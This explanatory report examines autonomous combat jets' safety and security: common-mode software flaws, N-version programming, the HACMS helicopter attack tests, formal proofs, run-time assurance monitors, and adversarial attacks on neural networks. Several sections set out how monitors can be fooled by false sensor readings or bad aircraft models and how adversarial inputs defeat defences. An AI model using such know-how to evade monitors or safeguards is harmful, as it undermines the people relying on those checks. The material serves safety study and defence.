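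The share of accidents caused by remote crews does not apply to autonomous jets. A Reaper pilot may land badly because the camera shows too little or the controls are confusing, while an autonomous jet lands itself. However, the jet's mission autonomy software has no long accident record. Reaper losses over Iran also cannot be used to predict how often a fast jet would be shot down, especially if it flies in front of crewed fighters to draw fire.

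A fair comparison would need crewed and autonomous aircraft of similar speed, age and equipment on similar missions. For each type, the Air Force would have to record flights, hours and landings, how dangerous the airspace was, and whether the aircraft completed its task. It would also have to distinguish damaged aircraft from destroyed ones, and deliberate sacrifices from unwanted losses. Investigators would need to list every contributing cause, including software and lost links, and give "unknown" its own category. Records of near misses would also help, because near misses are more common than crashes.

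Even with perfect records, it would take years to find out which kind of aircraft is lost more often. Suppose crewed fighters are known to lose two aircraft per 100,000 flight hours to accidents, and the true rate for CCA is twice that. The Air Force would need about 384,000 CCA flight hours before the expected difference, 15 losses instead of 8, stood out clearly from chance. A fleet of 150 jets, each flying 200 hours a year, would take almost 13 years to fly that many hours.

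## Can one flaw disable many aircraft at once?

A loss rate counts crashes over years of flying but doesn't show whether they happened one at a time or all at once. If every jet in a force runs the same program, one error could disable them all on the same day. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many units fail in the same way. It can happen to crewed aircraft too, as it did to the F-22s whose computers failed at the international date line.

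### Copies of one mistake

Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that if one weapon that chooses its own targets has a software flaw, others running the same software probably have it too. An enemy who finds a weakness in one can use it against the rest. The harm continues until a person notices and can intervene. Scharre calls the harm a weapon could do in that time its damage potential, which depends on its ammunition, rate of fire, range and the delay before anyone can stop it. For a fleet, commanders have to add up the damage potential of every copy in use.

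Scharre imagines the same faulty targeting program in several anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen, so it can hit only something close to that radar. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can strike only once. A reusable drone that needed no approval to fire could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

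If a person approves each shot, as in present US plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), that person can stop the shooting after the first mistake. But approving shots doesn't prevent a shared flaw from making the jets crash, fly home or fail to detect the enemy.

The board game Go shows how one weakness can be exploited repeatedly. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and colleagues, all Air Force officers, cites a 2023 result in which KataGo, a program that normally beats the best human players, lost more than 97 per cent of its games. The paper credits amateur players, but that figure came from games against a program trained to find KataGo's blind spots. People then learned the trick from those games and used it to beat KataGo themselves. The trick kept working because KataGo did not learn from one game to the next.

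### Accidents that nobody foresees

Scharre's argument draws on *Normal Accidents*, a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways its designers did not expect, and when a system is tightly coupled, each failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in systems with both traits may be rare but will happen eventually.

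His main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A second valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

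A software update can put the same new error overnight into all the jets that share the software. This links even jets on separate patrols, though they seem much less tightly coupled than the parts of a reactor.

Perrow's point that rare events become inevitable is partly arithmetic. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft each time it meets one, a million encounters will produce about 100 attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot missile batteries operated beneath 41,000 coalition sorties. The batteries engaged targets only 11 times, and two of those engagements destroyed friendly aircraft.

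Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some groups run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. People in these groups expect failures, report near misses and keep changing their procedures. Scharre gives the example of SUBSAFE, a safety programme that the US Navy created after losing the submarine USS *Thresher* in 1963. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the 40 years after SUBSAFE began, it lost one, which the programme had not certified.

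That is a strong record, even though submarines also improved in other ways. Scharre doubts that many different military units and countries could copy SUBSAFE's success. It would also be difficult to copy for CCA, because SUBSAFE depends on careful checks of design, materials and construction, while the Air Force wants to change some CCA software overnight. A high-reliability organisation also needs its people to report problems, but F-35 pilots habitually leave in-flight resets unreported.

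### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose 100 aircraft fly an operation and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k aircraft from 100. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a shared flaw, which has a 2 per cent chance of striking the whole force.

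| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of losing none | 13 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Chance of losing ten or more | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 50 |

The shared flaw is also harder to anticipate. Over ten operations, the force with independent failures would lose about 20 aircraft, while the force with the shared flaw would have an 82 per cent chance of losing none. Commanders of the second force could therefore easily conclude that their aircraft were safer.

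Even a small shared risk makes heavy losses much more likely. If a shared flaw accounts for a twentieth of the 2 per cent failure risk and independent failures account for the rest, the chance of losing ten or more aircraft is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 30 times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

A shared flaw affects only the aircraft that encounter its trigger. The computers on Airbus A330s shared the flaw that made Qantas flight 72 dive, but the trigger was so rare that investigators knew of no other accident caused by it. All eight F-22s encountered their trigger together because, Scharre reports, they were crossing the date line on the same deployment.

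An enemy can trigger a shared software flaw in many aircraft at the same time. For instance, a false satellite signal with the wrong date could reach every drone within range of the transmitter. If the trigger were a special manoeuvre, it would affect only the jets that detected it. The number of aircraft at risk therefore depends on how the trigger reaches them as well as how many share the software.

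### Do crews fail independently?

Scharre writes that, unlike copies of the same software, thousands of people are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake, though one person's mistake can kill many people. He is probably right about thousands of people, but his own account of the Patriot shows that a shared system can lead several crews into similar errors.

The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. Patriot crews had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The crews were different, but they had similar training, trusted the system too much, and used the same displays and faulty classification software.

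Fighter pilots also share training, tactics and intelligence. Suppose their intelligence is wrong on one day in ten. On those days each of 100 pilots has an 11 per cent chance of a serious failure, compared with 1 per cent on other days. The average is still two failures a day, but the chance of ten or more is now about 7 per cent, higher than for the shared software flaw. The chance of 30 or more is only about 1 in 50 million, because even on a bad day most pilots do not have a serious failure. In this invented example, partly correlated human errors can produce many bad days without threatening the whole force.

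A suspected equipment flaw can also take an entire crewed fleet out of service. In 2011 the Air Force grounded all its F-22s for more than four months over suspected problems with the pilots' oxygen supply. This made the aircraft as unavailable to commanders as if software had disabled them.

Uncrewed jets can also fail together when they depend on the same pilot. Browne and colleagues warn that when one pilot controls several CCA, shooting down that pilot removes all of them from the fight. They quote the Air Force secretary as saying in 2024 that a CCA would return to base by default if it lost communications. If each fighter controlled five CCA, an enemy could send ten home by shooting down two fighters. The CCA could stay if another aircraft took control in time, which the Air Force's plans allow for.

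### One correction for the whole fleet

The best argument for shared software is that engineers need to fix a mistake only once. They can then copy the fix to every jet, whereas instructors have to retrain pilots one by one, and some pilots will go back to the old habit under stress.

The difference is smaller for simple warnings. A commander can tell every pilot by radio not to trust a certain display, and most will understand at once. But hurried instructions to people can also fail. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. The crew whose battery later killed the F/A-18 pilot apparently did not realise that making the launchers ready would allow them to fire automatically again.

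Whether engineers can repair the software before an enemy does much damage depends on three quantities:

L = a × s × T

The number of aircraft lost equals the number of times a day the enemy can use the weakness, multiplied by its chance of success each time and by the number of days until the aircraft have the repair. With ten attempts a day and a 50 per cent chance of success, the Air Force would lose five aircraft a day. Engineers supplied a fix for the F-22's date-line fault in about two days, and at that speed the Air Force would lose ten aircraft. General Atomics took 44 days to return the YFQ-42A to flight after its crash. If the repair took that long, the Air Force would lose 220 aircraft, more than the roughly 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) it expects to buy by the end of the decade.

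The delay T includes the time it takes to notice that the losses have a common cause, which is difficult if the wrecks and their recordings lie in enemy territory. It also includes the time engineers need to find the flaw, correct it, test the correction and get it to every base. A commander can reduce losses sooner by keeping the jets out of the situation that triggers the flaw, or by grounding them, but the enemy still gains from their absence.

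An enemy could also keep a weakness secret until the most important day of a war, then use it against every jet in the air before the Air Force had a chance to repair it. Using the weakness earlier would reveal it, but a routine update might remove it by accident while the enemy waits. Frequent updates therefore help even when the Air Force does not know about the weakness, provided they do not introduce new ones.

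Engineers can repair every copy of a program with one correction only while the copies can still receive it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and technicians took days to repair them by hand.

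Trained software may also need more than one repair. KataGo's developers trained it against the strategy that had beaten it, but researchers then trained new opponents that beat the improved version.

### Would different programs fail differently?

A force could use several programs instead of relying on one. One method, N-version programming, takes a majority vote among separately written programs. It works very well if the programs fail independently.

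The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) did not fail independently. Students at two universities wrote the programs, which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial. In that trial, six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

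If pᵢ is the failure rate of version i and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same test is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails, found by multiplying together all the values of (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. This predicts about 127 shared failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

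Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this gives the same answer, but a small change in an angle near zero barely alters its cosine, so rounding hid the difference. More than one student also forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be either zero or 180 degrees. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

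Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested one short program and had not shown the method to be useless. In a recent replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding tools and tested 48 of the resulting programs. They found 429 shared failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been less than one.

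Majority voting suits questions with one right answer, such as whether three points lie on a line, but it is less useful for tactics. If one program selects a left turn, another a right turn and a third a climb, all three choices may be sensible, but a mixture of them may not be.

The Air Force could instead give different jets different mission autonomy software, which its common standard, A-GRA, makes easier. Suppose 50 jets run one program and 50 run another, and each program has a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all its jets. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance of losing all 100 jets is 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 50 if they all ran the same program. The average loss is still two jets, because the chance of losing half the force rises to about 4 per cent. If a flaw in one program means a 50 per cent chance of the same flaw in the other, the chance of losing all 100 is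 1 in 100, which is only half the single-program risk.

Companies such as Anduril, Collins and Shield AI write their own code and train their own networks, so an ordinary programming error or a backdoor in one product won't necessarily appear in another. But their programs may rely on the same intelligence about enemy aircraft, the same sensors and the same specification for what a CCA should do, and the companies may use the same AI coding tools. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures they studied to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Separate suppliers could misread a tactical requirement in the same way.

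Changing the mission autonomy software would not fix a fault like the one that destroyed the YFQ-42A, which was in the aircraft maker's autopilot. Having two models of jet gives some protection against such faults, since General Atomics and Anduril build their aircraft separately. Testers could measure how much the mission autonomy programs differ by running them through the same difficult situations and counting how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did. But the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier for those programs, and if most of the jets run that company's software, a flaw in it could disable most of the force.

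## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Running different software on different aircraft makes it less likely that one flaw will disable a whole force, but engineers still have to protect each program. The best public evidence that they can do this is a February 2017 helicopter flight during which hackers attacked the aircraft's software. The evidence for safeguards on machine-learning software is much weaker.

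### The helicopter that resisted its attackers

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA used it in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which looked for ways to build software that resists attack from the start. In 2013, professional hackers hired by DARPA tested the helicopter's original version. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers broke in within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving outside suppliers' components. The hackers could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

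The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground and runs the camera. The mission software was a single program of about 87,000 lines, so an intruder in one part could reach the rest. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They ran the old software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. This added no security by itself, but it let them start dividing the program.
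2. They separated the software that directs the flight from the software for the camera and the data recorder, and gave the camera and the recorder a virtual machine each.
3. They rewrote the flight part in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors.
4. They added a component that authenticates messages from the ground, and another that checks whether the sender may give that particular order.

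They ran all this on a kernel called seL4. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and it controls which programs can use which memory and devices. If the camera software tries to write into the flight software's memory, seL4 blocks it.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that attackers who had the design documents and source code spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the camera's virtual machine with full administrator rights, as if they had already broken into it. They still could not reach the flight software or disrupt anything outside the camera system.

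Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes two staged attacks during the flight on 9 February 2017. In the first, an infected maintenance device plugged into the data recorder introduced a virus designed to make the camera fold itself away. This worked on the original software, but seL4 confined the virus to the recorder. The second attack imitated a camera whose supplier had tampered with it. While the helicopter was set to circle whatever the camera was looking at, the camera software reported a false point outside the permitted area. A separate boundary check stopped the helicopter from flying there.

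DARPA presents the flight as a sign of great confidence because two test pilots were on board, but Klein and colleagues mention only one safety pilot, who touched nothing. According to Rockwell Collins, the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system, so the flight was safe whatever the new software did. Even so, the attackers found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts and called the final vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack".

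The separation worked partly because a helicopter can fly without its camera. An autonomous jet, however, needs its mission autonomy software. A kernel can stop that software from altering the flight-control code, but it has to let the software's steering commands through, including bad ones.

Collins Aerospace has run unmodified mission autonomy software on the seL4 kernel and real computer hardware, in a simulated surveillance mission by several drones (Cofer, 2025, *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*). Collins also makes Sidekick, a program that has flown the YFQ-42A, but this test does not show that seL4 protects the YFQ-42A or any other CCA.

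### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Suppose a program must keep a rudder command x within 20 degrees either way:

y = 20 if x > 20; y = −20 if x < −20; otherwise y = x

In each of the three cases, y lies between −20 and 20. This proof covers every value of x, while a tester could try only some. But it holds only if x is an ordinary number. Computers also store a special value for results such as zero divided by zero. That value is neither greater than 20 nor less than −20, so the program would pass it to the rudder. The proof also cannot show that 20 degrees is the right limit.

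The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proofs show that the code matches its specification, and that no program can alter or read another's data without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they leave open:

- The hardware must work as its manufacturer describes.
- About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory must not misbehave.
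- A spy may still learn secrets from how long operations take.

DARPA overstates the result when it says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay stuck in the camera's partition. Klein and colleagues report that the complete set of proofs applied only to the kernel's version for one ARM processor design, while the helicopter used an Intel chip. They also call the link between the proofs and the security of the whole system informal. The hackers' failure to escape during the test is good evidence that the partition held, but it is not a mathematical guarantee.

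The proofs did not cover some dangers. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so someone with stolen credentials could give that order too. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes a related criticism of the quadcopter that DARPA used as a test bed. The quadcopter's software was safe from malformed messages but not from harmful ones in the correct format. Proofs also cannot stop an enemy from jamming the radio.

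Correct code can also fail when it has wrong information about the aircraft. Boeing simulated an attack that made the helicopter's software register the aircraft as on the ground while it was in the air. The software switched to its gentler ground settings, which could not keep the helicopter stable, and the helicopter went out of control. The F-35 that crashed in Alaska made the same kind of switch without an attack. A rebuilt version of the ground detector withstood a simulated attack that used an arithmetic error, but Boeing judged a test near the real ground too risky.

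### A monitor that can take the controls

Run-time assurance limits the damage from software that nobody can fully verify. A simple, trusted monitor watches the complex software and overrides it when necessary. Many times a second, it does the following:

1. It measures the aircraft's height, speed and direction.
2. It takes the command that the complex software wants to carry out and predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later.
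3. It checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, the backup takes over.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) writes the switching rule roughly as

u = u₁ if the predicted state is in S; otherwise u = u₂

where u₁ is the command from the complex software, u₂ is the backup's command, and S is the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. S is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but no brakes can save it, to take an example from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

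Suppose a jet must stay above 300 metres. The backup controller levels the wings and pulls up, which slows the descent by 20 metres a second every second. A jet at height h that is descending at speed v is safe if

h − v²/(2 × 20) ≥ 300

A jet descending at 150 metres a second loses about 560 metres during the pull-up. Suppose it is at 1,000 metres, the complex software is commanding further descent, and the monitor checks once a second. If the monitor waited until its next check, the jet would be at 850 metres, and a pull-up would bottom out at about 290 metres, below the limit. The monitor therefore switches to the pull-up now, and the jet levels out at about 440 metres. With more frequent checks, it could switch later.

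If the altimeter reads 200 metres too high, the monitor switches at the same reading, but the jet is really at 800 metres and levels out at about 240, below the limit. With an error of 450 metres, the jet hits flat ground at sea level. The monitor has followed its rule correctly in both cases, and in the first its log would show a lowest height of 440 metres.

A second altimeter that works differently would help. But if the monitor always uses the lower reading, an enemy who makes just one altimeter read too low could cause the jet to pull up unnecessarily.

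The backup's model of the aircraft must also be correct. If the jet is heavier than the monitor assumes and the descent slows by only 15 metres a second every second, the pull-up uses 750 metres and ends at 250 metres. The incorrect weight and balance figures that brought down the YFQ-42A could therefore also cause a monitor to fail if it relied on them. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee based on a model fails when the aircraft differs too much from the model.

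This kind of safeguard has worked in the air. The best-known example is Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s out of dives. The Boeing 777 has a simpler secondary controller, based on the 747's, to keep the aircraft within limits, according to *Certified Control* (2021). The Little Bird's boundary check, also a monitor, compared the helicopter's position and velocity with a rectangle on the map and ordered the helicopter to circle inside it when it was about to leave. The check succeeded because it used the helicopter's own position instead of the camera's false one, so a spoofed satellite position might have defeated it.

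Run-time assurance suits software that changes often because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can replace the complex software without verifying the monitor again. The Air Force could load new tactics overnight and keep the same proven height limit, provided the aircraft itself had not changed.

Such a rule is much harder to write for tactics. A monitor can check whether a jet is too low, but to enforce "do not attack the wrong aircraft" it would have to identify each aircraft, which is the judgement the complex software may be getting wrong. An enemy might also exploit the backup, for example by forcing a jet down to its minimum height and waiting for the predictable pull-up.

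Salehi and Pattabiraman tested a learned monitor on a simulated quadcopter. The monitor corrects commands instead of switching to a backup, so the drone can continue its mission. But it learned its corrections from examples, so nobody has proved that they are safe.

### Proof and training for neural networks

Engineers can write down exactly what a kernel should do, but nobody can write a mathematical rule for which pictures show an enemy fighter. Proofs about neural networks therefore usually cover something narrower than whether the network identifies aircraft correctly.

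In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. For example, a proof might show that a network never orders a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Each network had only five inputs and 300 hidden units, but each unit could be on or off, allowing up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The researchers' method ruled out most combinations without trying them, but some proofs still took hours or days.

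Newer tools can analyze some networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that small changes to one particular image cannot change the network's answer. The proof does not cover images taken from a new angle or printed patches that greatly change a small area of the image.

Robustness training tries to make networks harder to fool without proving anything. For each picture x, the computer looks for the small change d that does most harm, then adjusts the weights θ to cope with it:

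minimise over θ the average of [maximum over d of L(f(x + d), y)]

As before, f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss. If the search for d takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computing.

Training can make image-recognition networks more resistant to attack, but only partly. A standard test uses tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Ordinary networks label nearly all of them correctly, but almost none under attack. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that still labelled about 74 per cent correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They predicted that bigger networks and more data would slowly raise this figure until it levelled off near 90 per cent. A combat aircraft has to deal with larger pictures, more kinds of object and attackers who don't keep to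 that limit.

Many defences have also proved weaker than they first appeared. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published ones and defeated six completely and one partly, often because the defence only made the usual attack harder to calculate.

In response to this problem, DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) produced Armory, a shared test bed on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Researchers using these tools are less likely to mistake a weak defence for a strong one, but the tools don't make any particular network safe.

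A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a team that attacks complete military systems, including autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles. This is closer to what an enemy would do than testing one neural network on photographs.

### Cyber tests, simulators and flights

The Little Bird project used all three main kinds of test, and each covered something the others could not.

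| Test | What the Little Bird's testers learned | What this kind of test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber test | Hackers inside the camera system could not get out | Routes that the hackers did not think of or had no time to try |
| Simulation | A false "on the ground" signal in flight would make the helicopter lose control | Anything that the simulator's designers left out or got wrong |
| Flight test | The rebuilt software still ran fast enough to fly the real aircraft | Rare events, and failures too dangerous to cause on purpose |

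The methods are most useful when engineers use the results of one in another. Suppose hackers find a way to delay a jet's height readings by half a second. The engineers could simulate 10,000 dives with that delay, then fly a few of them in a real jet at a safe altitude. If the jet loses 600 metres in a pull-up where the simulator predicted 560, they correct the simulator and rerun all 10,000 simulated dives.

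Even combined, these tests do not measure the rarest failures. Wrong intelligence about an enemy's weapons could also cause the same errors in both the simulator and the flight tests.

### The Pentagon's rules and its testers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

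The directive requires realistic tests before the weapon is fielded, including tests against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must keep an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. If the software changes, such as when a neural network learns from new data, the developers must test it again to show that its safety features still work. The directive does not set a maximum failure rate.

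Some weapons, mainly those that can select and attack targets without further human action, also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A CCA that fires only at targets chosen by a person, and has no mode for choosing its own, would count as semi-autonomous and could skip this review. If it lost its link, it could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

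The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so testing rules depend on outside reviewers to check the tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon office whose reports on the F-35 have exposed many gaps, approves test plans for major weapons and gives Congress an independent assessment. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support.

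Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The argument about delay has some merit, because a weapon can't protect anyone until it is delivered, and the services would still run their own tests.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. His objection matters especially for autonomous aircraft, because their frequent software changes produce more test results to interpret, and a service that wants a new jet quickly has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results in its favour. A smaller office could still do the job if it concentrated on the riskiest programmes, but it would have fewer specialists in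 cyberattacks and machine learning.

### Protecting an aircraft that is meant to be cheap

Safeguards work against the reasons for building uncrewed jets. A jet that carries 40 kilograms of spare computers, power supplies and antennas can carry that much less fuel. Human approval also delays firing. If two aircraft are closing at 500 metres a second and a supervisor needs 15 seconds to decide, the aircraft will be 7.5 kilometres closer before the jet can fire.

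Stronger software can require new hardware. Boeing had to replace the Little Bird's mission processor because the old one lacked features that seL4 relied on. In the Collins test, two applications did not fit on the only available processor core and had to run elsewhere.

Whether a safeguard is worth its price depends on how many losses it prevents. If commanders replace jets until the money runs out, the number of flights they get is

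N = B/(c × p)

where B is the budget, c the price of a jet and p the chance of losing it on each flight. Suppose the budget is $2 billion, each jet costs $20 million and the enemy destroys one in every 20 flights. That buys 2,000 flights. A safeguard that adds $2 million per jet and cuts the loss rate from 5 to 4 per cent raises the total to about 2,270. If it cuts the rate only to 4.7 per cent, the total falls to about 1,930, and the Air Force would do better to buy more unprotected jets.

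This calculation uses average losses, so it undervalues protection against a flaw that could disable every jet on the same day. It also treats every safeguard as a cost per aircraft. A spare computer adds cost and weight to each jet, but a proof or a cyber test costs about the same whether the Air Force buys 10 jets or 1,000. If proof and testing cost $30 million for a fleet of 150, they add $200,000 to the cost of each jet.

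If each of 50 updates needed a tenth of the original work, that total would rise to $180 million, or $1.2 million per jet. A small monitor that stayed the same through all 50 updates would avoid much of the repeated work for the limits it enforces, but each new set of tactics would still need its own tests.
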